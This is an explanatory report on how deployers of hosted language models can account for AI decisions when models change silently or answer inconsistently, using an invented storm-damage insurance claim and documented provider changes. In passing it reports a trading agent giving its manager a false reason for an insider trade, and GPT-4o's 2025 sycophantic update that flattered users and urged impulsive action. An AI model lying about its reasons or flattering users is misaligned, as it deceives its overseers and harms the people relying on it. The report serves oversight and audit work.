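# Accountability for AI decisions when a hosted model changes silently or answers inconsistently

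## Hosted models and the questions asked after a decision

A hosted model is an AI model that one company, the provider, runs on its computers and other organisations use over a network. Most are language models. A bank or an insurer, for example, sends text to the provider and gets text back. An organisation that uses such a model in its own product or decisions is a deployer. It pays for access but does not receive the model itself, so it cannot inspect the model or keep a copy.

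This arrangement complicates accountability, the obligation to explain a decision and answer for it. Lenders traditionally met that obligation by pointing to a human underwriter or rerunning a fixed model (Han, 2026, *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*). *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identifies three assumptions behind the existing rules for financial algorithms: someone has written down the logic of each decision, the firm's own records hold the system's state, and a validated version keeps giving the same result for the same inputs until the firm deliberately replaces it. Agents built on hosted language models can violate all three assumptions.

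### An invented insurance claim

The following example is invented. In March a customer asks a home insurer for 4,200 euros to replace roof tiles that a storm tore off. The policy covers storm damage only if gusts reached 75 kilometres an hour. An AI agent rejects the claim, and no employee reads the letter before it goes out. The customer complains in September.

Han describes an agent as a language model embedded in a larger program that can break a goal into tasks, call outside tools and data, keep track of earlier steps and revise its plan. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) defines an agent more simply as "a one-time instruction that keeps running". The agent starts on a schedule or a trigger, reads new information and acts. Here the trigger is a new claim form.

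The insurer's software first assembles a request. The system prompt comes first, with the insurer's standing instructions about policy rules and permitted outcomes, followed by the claim form and a list of tools the model may call. The software sends the request to an endpoint, which is a network address together with a model name. The provider may use a router to choose among several models or machines, and it may add its own instructions. Safety classifiers, which are separate models that screen for prohibited content, may block the request. Otherwise, serving software runs the model's weights, the numbers set during training, on the provider's chips.

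Deciding the claim takes three requests to the provider. The first reply is a request for the customer's policy, which the insurer's program looks up and sends back with the exchange so far. The second reply is a request for weather data. The program fetches and sends back a page from an outside weather service that lists a top gust of 71 kilometres an hour. The third reply contains the word "reject" and a reason. The program finds that word, closes the claim and sends the letter.

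| Part of the path | Role in the claim | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Claims software | Builds requests, runs tools, reads the verdict out of the reply | Insurer |
| Insurer's system prompt and tool list | Set the rules and the permitted actions | Insurer |
| Policy database | Supplies the terms of cover | Insurer |
| Weather page | Supplies the gust speed | Weather service |
| Router, safety classifiers, provider's own instructions | Direct, screen or supplement the request | Provider |
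| Model weights | Turn the text so far into scores for the next word | Provider, or the separate developer whose model it hosts |
| Sampling settings | Govern how software picks a word from those scores | Insurer where the provider allows it, otherwise provider |
| Serving software and hardware | Carry out the arithmetic | Provider |

The served system is everything that shapes an answer apart from the material in the case itself: the weights, system prompts, router, classifiers, sampling settings, serving software and hardware. No single company controls it. *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models* (Percy and d'Avila Garcez, 2026) argues that in the early 2020s it was reasonable to build accountability around the team that developed an application, but that accountability should now follow the supply chain of model developers, application developers and users,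 partly because developers revise leading models without publishing schedules in advance.

The code that extracts a decision from a model's reply can change the outcome of a case. In *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026), the test program looked for a verdict such as "escalate" or "dismiss" in each reply. When it found none, it filled in the last verdict on the task's list, and the logs do not distinguish those defaults from verdicts that a model wrote. An insurer with similar code could reject a claim that the model never rejected.

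### How a model arrives at a word

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For Anthropic's Claude models a token averages about 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. At each step the model assigns a score to every token in its vocabulary, and software converts the scores into probabilities with a formula called the softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

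Here *z<sub>i</sub>* is the score of token *i*, *p<sub>i</sub>* is its probability, and *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the software favours high scores. The sum runs over all tokens, so the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose the agent chooses its verdict from only two tokens, "reject" with a score of 3 and "approve" with a score of 2. At a temperature of 1, the formula gives "reject" a probability of e³/(e³ + e²), or 20.09/27.47, which is about 73%. The University of New Mexico's *LLM literacy series* uses 0.2, 0.7 and 1.4 as examples of low, medium and high temperatures. At those temperatures, the probability of "reject" is 99%, 81% and 67%.

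The software then samples, meaning it draws a token at random according to the probabilities. It adds the token to the text and repeats the step for the next one. If the insurer sent this claim a thousand times at a temperature of 1, and the scores at the verdict stayed the same, it would get roughly 730 rejections and 270 approvals, although nobody had changed anything. An early draw can matter more than the final one because every later probability depends on the text so far. For example, a different word in the first reply might lead the agent to skip the weather lookup.

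The formula would divide by zero at a temperature of zero, so software takes the token with the highest score instead. Han measured the effect of temperature on a small model run locally, using 32 constructed financial cases with five repetitions of each. At temperature zero, all five repetitions of each case gave the same action. With temperature and random seed left unset, the most common action in each case accounted for 83% of the answers on average.

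Deployers of hosted models cannot rely on this remedy. Anthropic warns that identical inputs may produce different outputs even at temperature zero. This variation comes from the arithmetic of the computers that run the model. Some providers no longer offer the setting. Han's requests to Claude Opus 5 with temperature zero returned an error. Where a provider accepts a seed, a number that fixes the random draws, it helps in the short run, but Cohere warns that model updates may invalidate it.

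### Four questions for an investigator

When the complaint arrives, the insurer's investigator needs to know what happened in March. The question concerns one event, so the suitable method is reconstruction, which means using records to establish what took place without running anything again. Ren and colleagues propose judging the records by whether a reviewer can recover from them alone the inputs, the context that the agent retrieved, its tool calls, its output and any human intervention. *Who Can Say No?* proposes that insurers, among others, also record who could have overruled the model.

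An agent's decision alone shows very little about how it was reached. *DNative-Twin* (Pang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes two purchasing decisions that both end in "approve". In one, the agent reads a current supplier alert, applies the valid policy and gets a successful budget check. In the other, the alert is stale, the budget check times out and an informal override leads to the approval. The agent's stated reason can't replace records either. Ren and colleagues cite an experiment in which a trading agent gave its manager a false reason for an insider trade.

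The investigator will also ask which served system produced the rejection. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026), which describes the author's own recording tool for agents, gives a compliance officer's version of this question, in which an auditor wants to know which model processed a certain person's data on 15 March. Reconstruction can answer this too, but only as far as the records go. The insurer can log its own prompt and the model name it requested, but only the provider knows what system ran under that name, and a version identifier covers only part of that system.

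To estimate how often that system would have made the same decision, the investigator needs many reruns. A rerun sends the original request to a model again and records the new answer. With the two-token probabilities above, a single rerun of the unchanged March system at a temperature of 1 would approve the claim 27% of the time, so one new answer is little evidence of whether the original rejection was a fluke. Checking whether all the answers agree is not enough either, because the chance of agreement depends on the number of runs. Khatchadourian calculates that if a system gives one verdict with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, three runs are unanimous 73% of the time, but eight runs only 43%. The investigator should therefore report the count of each verdict and the number of runs.

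Rerunning a request months after a decision tests the current system, which may differ from the one used for the decision. Seyedkazemi Ardebili calls a rerun "a new experiment, not a reproduction". Sometimes a rerun is impossible. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) record that the company retired Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2026, after which every request to that model on its own service returns an error. An insurer that had used the model in March could not have rerun its requests in September, unless it could get the access that Anthropic offers to some outside researchers.

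The remaining question is attribution, which means establishing which component, change or choice caused the decision, and so which party may have to answer for it. The insurer wrote the system prompt, picked the weather service and let letters go out unread, and any of these choices may explain the outcome even if the provider changed nothing.

Replay is a narrower operation that can help with attribution. It runs the agent's surrounding program again but supplies the recorded outputs of the model and the tools. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes one way to do this, in which software stores each model response under a fingerprint of the complete request and returns it when the program later issues a request with the same fingerprint. Replay therefore tests whether the insurer's own code closes the claim when given the recorded replies and tool results. No model runs, so replay cannot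 show what a model would decide. The literature uses the word inconsistently. Khatchadourian uses "replay" to mean a repeated execution of the agent, which this report calls a rerun.

### Why March and September can disagree

Suppose the investigator runs the claim through the agent again in September and the agent approves it. The served system may have changed because the provider put new weights behind the endpoint or edited its own instructions, or because the insurer reworded its prompt. A change is silent if it affects answers and nobody discloses it to users when it happens.

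The served system may also be the same as it was in March, and the two answers may differ only because its output varies from one run to the next. Nondeterminism is this variation between answers to identical requests when nobody has changed the system. It includes variation from sampling and from the arithmetic effects that remain at temperature zero.

The inputs may also have changed. Suppose the weather service has since corrected its figure from 71 to 78 kilometres an hour. The September agent reads a different page and properly reaches a different verdict. Chawla and Koul (2026) write in *Chronicle* that a rerun seldom repeats an agent's original path, partly because tools read changing data, the model's own computation varies, and a run can diverge at many steps.

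These explanations have different consequences for the insurer and the customer. If the weather page was corrected, the agent may have applied the rule properly to a wrong fact. If the model was nondeterministic, the question is whether the insurer should have let a system whose answers vary so much reject claims that no person had read. If the model changed, it is still unclear whether the March system was sound. As Ren and colleagues point out, an auditor who reruns a decision and gets a different answer cannot tell from the answer alone which explanation is true, and more than one may be true.

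With records, the investigator can separate some of these causes. If the insurer kept the March weather page, the investigator can give it to the September agent in place of the live one, which removes changed inputs from the comparison. Repeating that run a hundred times shows how widely the September system's answers vary. It is harder to tell whether the system changed or the March rejection was random variation, because there is only one March decision to compare with. If 95 of the hundred September runs approve the claim, a system that rejects it 5% of the time could have produced the March letter without any change. That system would also reject about 500 of 10,000 similar claims. To tell a changed system from random variation, the investigator needs either a record of what changed or a set of repeated runs from March.

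### Accountability without exact repetition

An insurer can't rerun a human claims handler's decision either. It accounts for the decision from the file, which shows what documents the handler saw, what rule they applied and who signed it off. A similar file works for an agent. With the March weather page on record, the insurer can tell the customer that the rejection was based on a gust of 71 kilometres an hour, accept the corrected figure and pay, regardless of what the current model would output for the claim.

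Perfect repetition does not establish that a model's decisions are sound. In one of Han's tests, a small model at temperature zero repeated its complete record on each of 32 real credit applications. It approved all 32, including 12 that an older credit model had denied.

Han also shows that a model can answer consistently and still be the wrong version for auditing a past decision. Han took a simple statistical credit model with no randomness and refreshed it with more data, leaving the code and thresholds unchanged. The old version gave one applicant a risk score of 0.5580, above the denial threshold of 0.55, and denied the application. The new version gave the same applicant 0.5488 and referred them for review. Each version gave the same answer all ten times it was run. An auditor with only the new version could neither reproduce the denial nor explain it. With the old version, Han reproduced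 the denial and could test the stated reasons by changing one factor at a time and checking that the score fell below the threshold as those reasons predicted.

If the insurer kept only its letter, nobody could establish whether the weather page listed 71, the lookup failed and the model supplied its own number, or the claims software filled in a default. Pang and colleagues found a similar problem in a controlled test. A detector that compared only the recorded structure of decisions classed as harmless all 40 cases in which a tool had timed out unobserved.

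Han's standard is stricter than keeping a good file. Under it, an organisation should delegate a decision to an agent only while it retains enough evidence to explain the decision and materially reconstruct how the system reached it. Ideally, that evidence includes the model itself. Where a provider will not release the model, Han advises delegating less or running a model locally. This seems more than the customer in the storm claim needs, since that dispute is about a gust speed and a rule. The stricter standard would matter much more to a customer who alleged that the agent treats identical claims unequally. That allegation concerns the rate at which the March system rejected such claims. The insurer could have measured the rate in March by sending the same claim repeatedly, but once the provider has withdrawn that system, the rate cannot be recovered from an ordinary file holding a single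 verdict.

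## What a model name fixes and what can change around it

In March, the insurer logged the model name it requested. To know what that entry proves, the investigator has to know which parts of the served system stay the same as long as the name does.

Strictly speaking, two answers come from the same version only if every layer of the system, from the weights to the hardware, was identical for both. A name fixes a layer if that layer cannot change while the name accepts requests. A snapshot is one fixed set of weights under its own identifier, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, so its name fixes the weights, but the other layers can still change. An alias is a name that the provider can point to a different snapshot, so it does not fix even the weights. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) counts ten documented releases in nineteen months behind one alias, DeepSeek's deepseek-chat.

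### What a deployer can see of each layer

The provider controls most of the layers, and a deployer can see little of what happens to them.

| Layer | What a deployer can see |
|---|---|
| Weights | The identifier, which the provider asserts and the deployer cannot check |
| Numerical precision | Usually nothing |
| System prompts | Its own prompt, and the provider's only if published |
| Router | Usually nothing |
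| Safety classifiers | A refusal, sometimes with a category |
| Sampling logic | The settings it sent |
| Serving software and hardware | At most a fingerprint code, which has proved an imperfect guide |

Numerical precision is the number of bits used to store each weight, and the provider chooses it. A model with 120 billion weights takes about 240 gigabytes at 16 bits each and about 60 at 4 bits, so a provider can save a lot of memory by rounding the weights, which is called quantisation. Rounding shifts the model's scores slightly. If it narrowed the gap between the scores for "reject" and "approve" in the storm claim from 1 to 0.8, the probability of rejection at a temperature of 1 would fall from 73% to 69%, or about 40 fewer rejections in a thousand runs. Abraham and Bucknall looked at seven companies that host other developers' models, and only Together AI disclosed the precision of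 the models it serves.

Outsiders cannot inspect the system prompts that providers use in production, so Abraham and Bucknall left them out of their measurements. Some companies publish the prompts of their consumer products. Anthropic began publishing those of its Claude web and mobile apps in August 2024, noting that they do not apply to the API, the programming interface through which an insurer's software would reach the model. xAI published the prompts of its Grok chatbot in May 2025. The insurer could not learn from either publication whether a provider had added instructions to its claims requests. It can track its own prompt more easily, provided it keeps a copy. OpenAI used to let deployers store reusable prompts on its servers, but it set 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for that feature and told them to move the text into their own code.

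Routing is just as hard to observe, because no provider in Abraham and Bucknall's sample reports in its API responses which route a request took. Safety classifiers are partly visible. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* explains that Fable 5, unlike Mythos 5, has classifiers that can decline a request, and that a refusal includes information on which classifier declined. But an ordinary answer would not show a deployer that the provider had replaced a classifier, as Anthropic did in July 2026 when it redeployed Fable 5 with a new filter and unchanged weights.

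A classifier can also change how a request is answered instead of blocking it. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* reports that Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Fable described silently degrading answers to requests about developing frontier language models, including by altering the prompt. After public criticism, Anthropic replaced this with a visible switch to another model. The name "Fable" would have been accurate under either arrangement.

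Providers have been taking more control over sampling. In July 2026, Google deprecated three sampling settings in its Gemini API (temperature, plus top_p and top_k, which limit which tokens the software may draw). Anthropic removed the same three from its main Python library in August. An insurer that cannot choose these settings cannot record them. The software and hardware that run a model can also change. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) cites OpenAI's statement that its infrastructure configuration changes a few times a year, which can alter the output of an unchanged model. The paper notes that providers give dates when they replace or retire a model, but generally not when they change how they serve one.

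### What providers promise about names

According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, each model ID refers to one fixed snapshot, and the company does not update its weights or configuration. The request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can still change. Anthropic says these infrastructure updates occasionally produce "minor differences in observable behavior" and are the most likely cause when customers notice an unexpected difference. It does not define "minor" or say whether "configuration" includes numerical precision. In the quantisation example, the rejection rate moved by four percentage points. Nobody would notice that change in a single letter, but it would affect hundreds of customers in a batch of 10,000 similar claims.

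Before the 4.6 generation, Anthropic put a date in each snapshot's ID, as in claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929, and the shorter claude-sonnet-4-5 was an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that version. From 4.6 onwards, the undated name refers to a specific snapshot. An investigator who finds "claude-sonnet-4-6" in a log therefore knows which weights the provider promised. If the log says "claude-sonnet-4-5", the investigator also needs the date of the request and a record of which snapshot the alias pointed to at that time.

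The table below compares Anthropic's rules with those of OpenAI, Google, Mistral (*Model lifecycle policy*) and Together AI (*Deprecations*). The notice periods for Anthropic and Google come from Facchini, who read the providers' public documents on 29 October 2026. These periods apply to generally available models, those released for ordinary production use.

| Company | Names meant to fix the weights | Names that can move | Stated minimum notice | What an old name does |
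|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Model IDs | Short aliases of models before 4.6 | 60 days | Returns an error |
| OpenAI | Dated snapshots | Aliases such as chat-latest | 6 months, or 3 for specialised variants | Stops working on the standard API |
| Google | Stable version names, until Google replaces the model | "Latest" aliases | None for stable models | Stops working or leads to a successor |
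| Mistral | Names with major and minor version | "Latest" and major-version aliases | 6 months | Returns an error |
| Together AI | Model names, until a redirect | Names of models that receive an "upgrade" | 3 days for a redirect, 2 to 3 weeks for a removal | Leads to a successor or stops working |

Providers often change which model an alias points to. OpenAI's *Changelog* records a new snapshot behind chat-latest on 24 November 2026. OpenAI promises to update the alias regularly and recommends other models for production. Google's *Model versions* describes an alias that always points to the latest stable Gemini model. Mistral's table of lifecycle stages has a column headed "Silent updates", with "Yes" for experimental and preview models and "No" for generally available ones. Mistral also warns that an alias may expose users to silent changes in behaviour and price.

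Mistral and OpenAI have both given less notice than their policies state. Mistral announced on 27 February 2026 that it would retire mistral-large-2411, and did so on 31 May. OpenAI announced on 14 October 2026 that GPT-4.1 would shut down on 14 January 2027, giving three months' notice instead of six. Its policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but Facchini found no stated reason. Facchini could compare the stated period with the notice given only in these two cases. OpenAI gave a full six months' notice before the shutdown of GPT-5.

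Even six months' notice would leave the insurer little time. If a provider had announced the model's retirement on the day of the March decision, access would have ended at about the time the customer complained. Facchini found no standard contract that guarantees a stable model. Anthropic's 60-day notice period appears in its documentation but not in its commercial terms, so the company can change it. Privately negotiated contracts may differ.

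A provider can also restrict access to a model before retiring it. In September 2026, Google limited its Gemini 2.5 models to customers who had actively used them before. The insurer could keep sending requests, but an outside auditor who had not actively used the models could not rerun the claim independently.

### When an old name leads to a new model

When a retired model name returns an error, the deployer at least learns that something has changed, whereas a redirect keeps the software running. Google released gemini-3.7-flash for general use on 13 August 2026, and eight weeks later it began sending requests for that model to gemini-3.8-flash. Facchini notes that Google disclosed the switch in its changelog but not in the model's responses. An investigator who reran a September request in November under the same name would be testing gemini-3.8-flash.

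Together AI's redirection of Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 is harder to justify. In January 2026 the company began sending requests for that model to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. Chauvin, in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, calls the second model "entirely different" and the redirection silent, though publicly announced. The change was not strictly silent, since it was announced, but a deployer that missed the notice could have kept using the old name without knowing that another model was writing its answers.

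Together AI's rule is to redirect a name to a new release when the release is an upgrade within materially the same lineage, but not when the architecture, behaviour or price changes substantially, because then "a silent redirect would be misleading". Its table describes the Ministral switch as "Same lineage, upgraded version". That seems generous, since the replacement has twice as many weights, 14 billion against 7 billion. Together AI's *Serverless deprecation and migration FAQ* warns that a replacement will not always behave exactly the same and advises customers to test it first, but three days' notice leaves little time for testing.

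A log entry with only the name "DeepSeek-V3" and the same host could refer to any of three sets of weights. According to *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark of how coding agents drift over long sessions, the endpoint served a later release called V3-0324 from March 2025. Together AI now lists the name as redirected to V3.1 but gives no date for the redirect. The same page lists V3.1 as removed from the shared service on 14 May 2026.

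### When another model answers the request

A provider may also pass a single request to a different model. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes this feature on its API. The deployer must switch it on, either by naming up to three substitute models or by accepting Anthropic's default choice. Only a refusal by a safety classifier triggers it, so if the requested model is overloaded or fails, the deployer gets an error. The eligible substitutes are older or less capable models. For example, Anthropic's *Fallback credit* lists Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 for Claude Fable 5.1.

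The model named in the request is then not the one that wrote the answer. The response's "model" field gives the model that wrote the returned message, and a usage record lists each attempt. The insurer has to log the right field at the right moment. If the software receives the reply in pieces and a classifier stops the first model midway, the first piece contains the requested model's name, and the substitute's name arrives later. A program that logs only the first piece would wrongly attribute the whole answer to the requested model.

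A fallback can also change which model handles later steps of the same case. Anthropic remembers the substitute for about an hour and may send later requests in that conversation straight to it. Those replies lack the marker that shows a handover, because no model declined that turn, but the "model" field is still correct. Anthropic does not publish its default substitutes for each model and may revise them, so a deployer that needs to know in advance which models could decide a claim should name its own. For logging, the UK AI Security Institute's *Fallbacks* says that the institute's evaluation software, Inspect, records which model served each generation.

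Leaving fallback off avoids the mixed identity, but software could then record a classifier's refusal as a rejected claim. Anthropic returns a refusal as a normal, successful response whose text may be empty, and some programs, like the test program Khatchadourian examined, fill in a default verdict when they find none.

### The same open weights on several hosts

Some developers release their models' weights for anyone to download, and many companies then host the same model. The insurer could keep a copy to show what the weights were, but that would not show how a particular host had served them. Abraham and Bucknall give the example of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, which Together AI serves in a format of about 4 bits per weight and Groq serves at a precision it does not disclose.

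*The name is not the model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares two routes to a model of the same name through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to different hosts. On one route, about one refusal in ten cited a numbered "STRICT REFUSAL" rule that was absent from the logged system prompt; this never happened on the other route. The model may have invented the rule, or a hidden layer at the host may have supplied it, and a caller cannot tell which. For the insurer, a log that names an open model is incomplete unless it also names the host, and a service that chooses hosts automatically has to report which one it used.

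Replicate, another host, comes closest to naming models exactly. It identifies each deployed version by a content hash, a short code computed from the version's files, so any change to the files changes the code. Older versions remain available under their codes. Abraham and Bucknall found nothing equivalent elsewhere, and they take Replicate's practice as evidence that providers could identify versions exactly if they chose to. This evidence is weaker for the largest closed models, whose routers and classifiers may not be part of any single package of files.

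### Whether a safety evaluation covers the system in use

The insurer may have read the provider's published safety tests before adopting a model. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a 2026 review of public documentation from seven model developers and six hosting companies, examines whether an outsider can connect such tests to the system that answers requests. Its three conditions are that the documentation identifies the version the provider tested, the API shows an identifier for the version in service, and the provider explains when a change in behaviour leads to new tests or narrows its earlier safety claims. None of the 13 companies met all three.

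The review also reports four small probes of deployed systems. One examined replies that steer the user towards something safer without refusing outright. Another compared endpoints serving DeepSeek V3, a third varied the language of requests to a single deployment, and the last sent requests under deterministic settings over 30 days. Behaviour could differ by type of response, host, language and date. The reviewers could not attribute the differences to a particular cause because no public information linked the tested version to the served one. Four small probes cannot show how common such variation is, and a provider may hold internal records that would explain it.

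Abraham and Bucknall found the same gap in an overlapping group of nine developers, seven of which publish numerical safety results. In its GPT-5 system card, OpenAI reports scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while its API offers gpt-5-2025-08-07, and it does not specify in the card which snapshot produced the scores. Anthropic came closest to closing the gap by stating in its Claude Opus 4.7 card that the tests used the final released snapshot, although some figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest across several internal versions, including ones without safeguards. No developer gave outsiders a way to verify that the system it served matched the one it tested.

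The insurer could run its own tests on the model, but the terms of service may not allow that either. Six of the nine developers either prohibit benchmarking or restrict competing uses in language that could cover benchmarking. One researcher scored the companies, and a co-author checked the evidence behind each score.

### What happens to retired weights

When a provider retires a model, customers lose ordinary access, but the provider may keep the weights. Anthropic has committed to preserving its models' weights for the lifetime of the company. Facchini's comparison lists no such commitment from the other providers. Preservation does not entitle the insurer or its customer to use the weights, and Anthropic's programme for continued access is for researchers. OpenAI says that some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity through its sales team after a model's shutdown date.

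Together AI offers retired open models on machines reserved for one customer. Five of the seven models in its latest list of scheduled removals are available this way on demand. For the other two, customers would need a monthly reservation or a different model. A cloud service may also keep a model available after its developer retires it. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September.

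An insurer that used an open model could have saved the weights in March. With a closed model, it would depend on the provider to preserve both the weights and the rest of the system. If Anthropic reloaded the March model for a court, its answers would pass through the current classifiers, sampling logic and serving software unless the company had also preserved the March versions.

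## Documented changes to models, serving software and system prompts

Customers have complained since at least 2023 that a hosted model got worse while its name stayed the same. The same complaint from the insurer's investigator could have several explanations. The provider may have announced a new version and the insurer missed the notice. The provider may have deliberately made a change without announcing it, such as adding a line to the system prompt. An accidental fault, such as a bug in the serving software, may have gone undisclosed because the provider hadn't noticed it. Or nothing may have changed, and the insurer is reading too much into a few bad answers.

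In *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren't convinced*, the programmer Simon Willison (2023) thought people were complaining about OpenAI's GPT-4 because they noticed more flaws once the novelty had worn off. But he also complained about "the lack of release notes". Without such notes, no customer could check whether he was right.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

Willison's title refers to *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, for which Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) sent the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the two models behind ChatGPT at the time. They used a temperature of 0.1 to limit random variation and kept the default system prompt. The table gives the results for five of their eight tasks.

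| Task | What the percentage measures | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this number prime? (1,000 questions) | Correct answers | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| Sensitive questions (100) | Direct answers | 21.0% | 5.0% | 2.0% | 8.0% |
| Opinion survey (1,506) | Questions answered | 97.6% | 22.1% | 94.3% | 96.7% |
| Writing code (50) | Replies that ran and passed tests as delivered | 52.0% | 10.0% | 22.0% | 2.0% |
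| US medical licensing questions (340) | Correct answers | 86.6% | 82.1% | 54.3% | 54.7% |

The prime-number prompt included an instruction to think step by step. GPT-4 followed it in March, and its replies averaged 638 characters. In June they averaged about 4 characters, the length of "[No]". The June version labeled almost every number composite, and it got about half right because half of the numbers were composite.

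Chen and colleagues also checked whether chance could account for the differences. When they ran the opinion survey twice on each version of GPT-3.5, 2.8% of the answers changed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, compared with 27% between the two versions.

Many readers took the study as proof that GPT-4 had deteriorated. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) objected that this reading confused capability with behaviour. A capability is something a model can do given a suitable prompt, while behaviour is what it does in response to a particular one. Models acquire their capabilities mainly in pre-training, which developers do not repeat because it takes months for the largest models. Developers regularly redo fine-tuning, a cheaper later stage that shapes behaviour. One would therefore expect a model's behaviour to shift between versions while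 its capabilities stay much the same.

The first version of the study asked only about primes, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence came from testing the same models on 500 composite numbers. GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" in March and "composite" in June, while GPT-3.5 switched from "composite" to "prime". On this reading, GPT-4 could never test for primes, so it had not lost that ability.

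Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers of their own, and the figures in the table come from that revision. The March GPT-4 got 98% of the primes and 70% of the composites right. A model that nearly always guessed "prime" would have failed on almost all the composites, so this result seems to contradict the objection. But the objection survives at least in part, because the two teams used different composites. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from those between 1,000 and 20,000, about four in five of which are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded every number with a factor below 30. A model that spots easy factors and otherwise mostly guesses "prime" would do well on the first set and badly on the second.

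In the coding test, GPT-4 had started by June to put formatting marks around its programs, although the prompt asked for code only, and the marks stopped the replies from running. After Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, 70% of the June programs passed, compared with 52% in March. The model had become better at writing code, but software that ran its replies unedited worked far less often.

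Accountability depends on a model's behaviour rather than its capability. If an insurer's program looks for the word "reject" in a reply, it can miss a rejection that the model now phrases differently, even though the model can still write the word. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a change in behaviour can hurt users about as much as a lost capability, since prompts and software tuned to the old behaviour may stop working.

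The study compared dated snapshots that OpenAI offered side by side, and it shows how far two successive versions of a model can differ. It is often cited as evidence that models change silently, but a deployer that had requested the March snapshot by its identifier would have kept the March behaviour until OpenAI withdrew it, which at the time meant a few months.

### Early assurances that served models do not change

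Logan Kilpatrick of OpenAI responded to the 2023 complaints by saying "The API does not just change without us telling you" and that the API's models were static. Willison pointed out that this did not cover ChatGPT, which he suspected OpenAI updated much more often.

Anthropic faced similar complaints about Claude 3 in April 2024. Jason Clinton, an Anthropic employee whose reply Willison (2024) reproduced, wrote that tens of thousands of identical servers loaded the same unchanging model file and ran the same software. He added that the company had not changed the temperature and that he could see nowhere for drift to arise.

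Kilpatrick's assurance was about models and included little about the software around them. Clinton's also covered the software and may have been accurate when he gave it. But it did not describe Anthropic's service sixteen months later, when the company served Claude on three kinds of chips, each needing its own optimisations.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI replaced the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT with a retrained one under the same name. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new model was sycophantic. It flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

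OpenAI traced this to how it had retrained the model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and in an early assessment OpenAI said it believed that this signal and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

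Before release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy, and the company decided to release the model because of the users' reactions, which it later called "the wrong call".

By Sunday 27 April, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear to OpenAI. Late that night it edited the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. In less than a week, ChatGPT users had gone from the old weights to the new weights, then to the new weights with a revised prompt, and then back to the old weights, all under the name GPT-4o. Someone trying to establish which system gave a piece of advice on that Monday would need more than the name and the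 date.

OpenAI admitted that it had not proactively announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle, and that its release notes contained too little about what had changed. The update is the clearest example among these cases of a deliberate change that users could learn about only from the answers. The company promised to announce even subtle ChatGPT updates, along with their known limitations, and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

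OpenAI made the change in ChatGPT, where users could not choose a dated version. An insurer calling a dated GPT-4o snapshot through the API would have kept the weights it had tested.

### Anthropic's three infrastructure faults of 2025

By late August 2025, developers were sharing examples of poor answers from Claude on Reddit, X and YouTube. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* recounts that some suspected Anthropic of throttling the service or secretly swapping models. Answers had worsened, but the cause was three separate faults in the systems that serve Claude. Anthropic denied that it ever reduces quality because of demand or server load.

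According to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), the first fault began on 5 August, when the router started sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for a forthcoming option with much longer inputs. At first, this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) also reports the 16% figure, which covers only the routing fault.

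The router tended to keep sending a conversation to the same server, even when it was the wrong kind. Suppose the storm claim's three requests had been sent in that hour. If the router had chosen a server independently for each request, the chance of at least one being misrouted would have been 1 − 0.84³, or 41%. Because it tended to reuse the same server, the chance was probably closer to 16%, but all three requests in an affected claim would probably have been misrouted. Over the whole period, about 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent, had at least one message misrouted.

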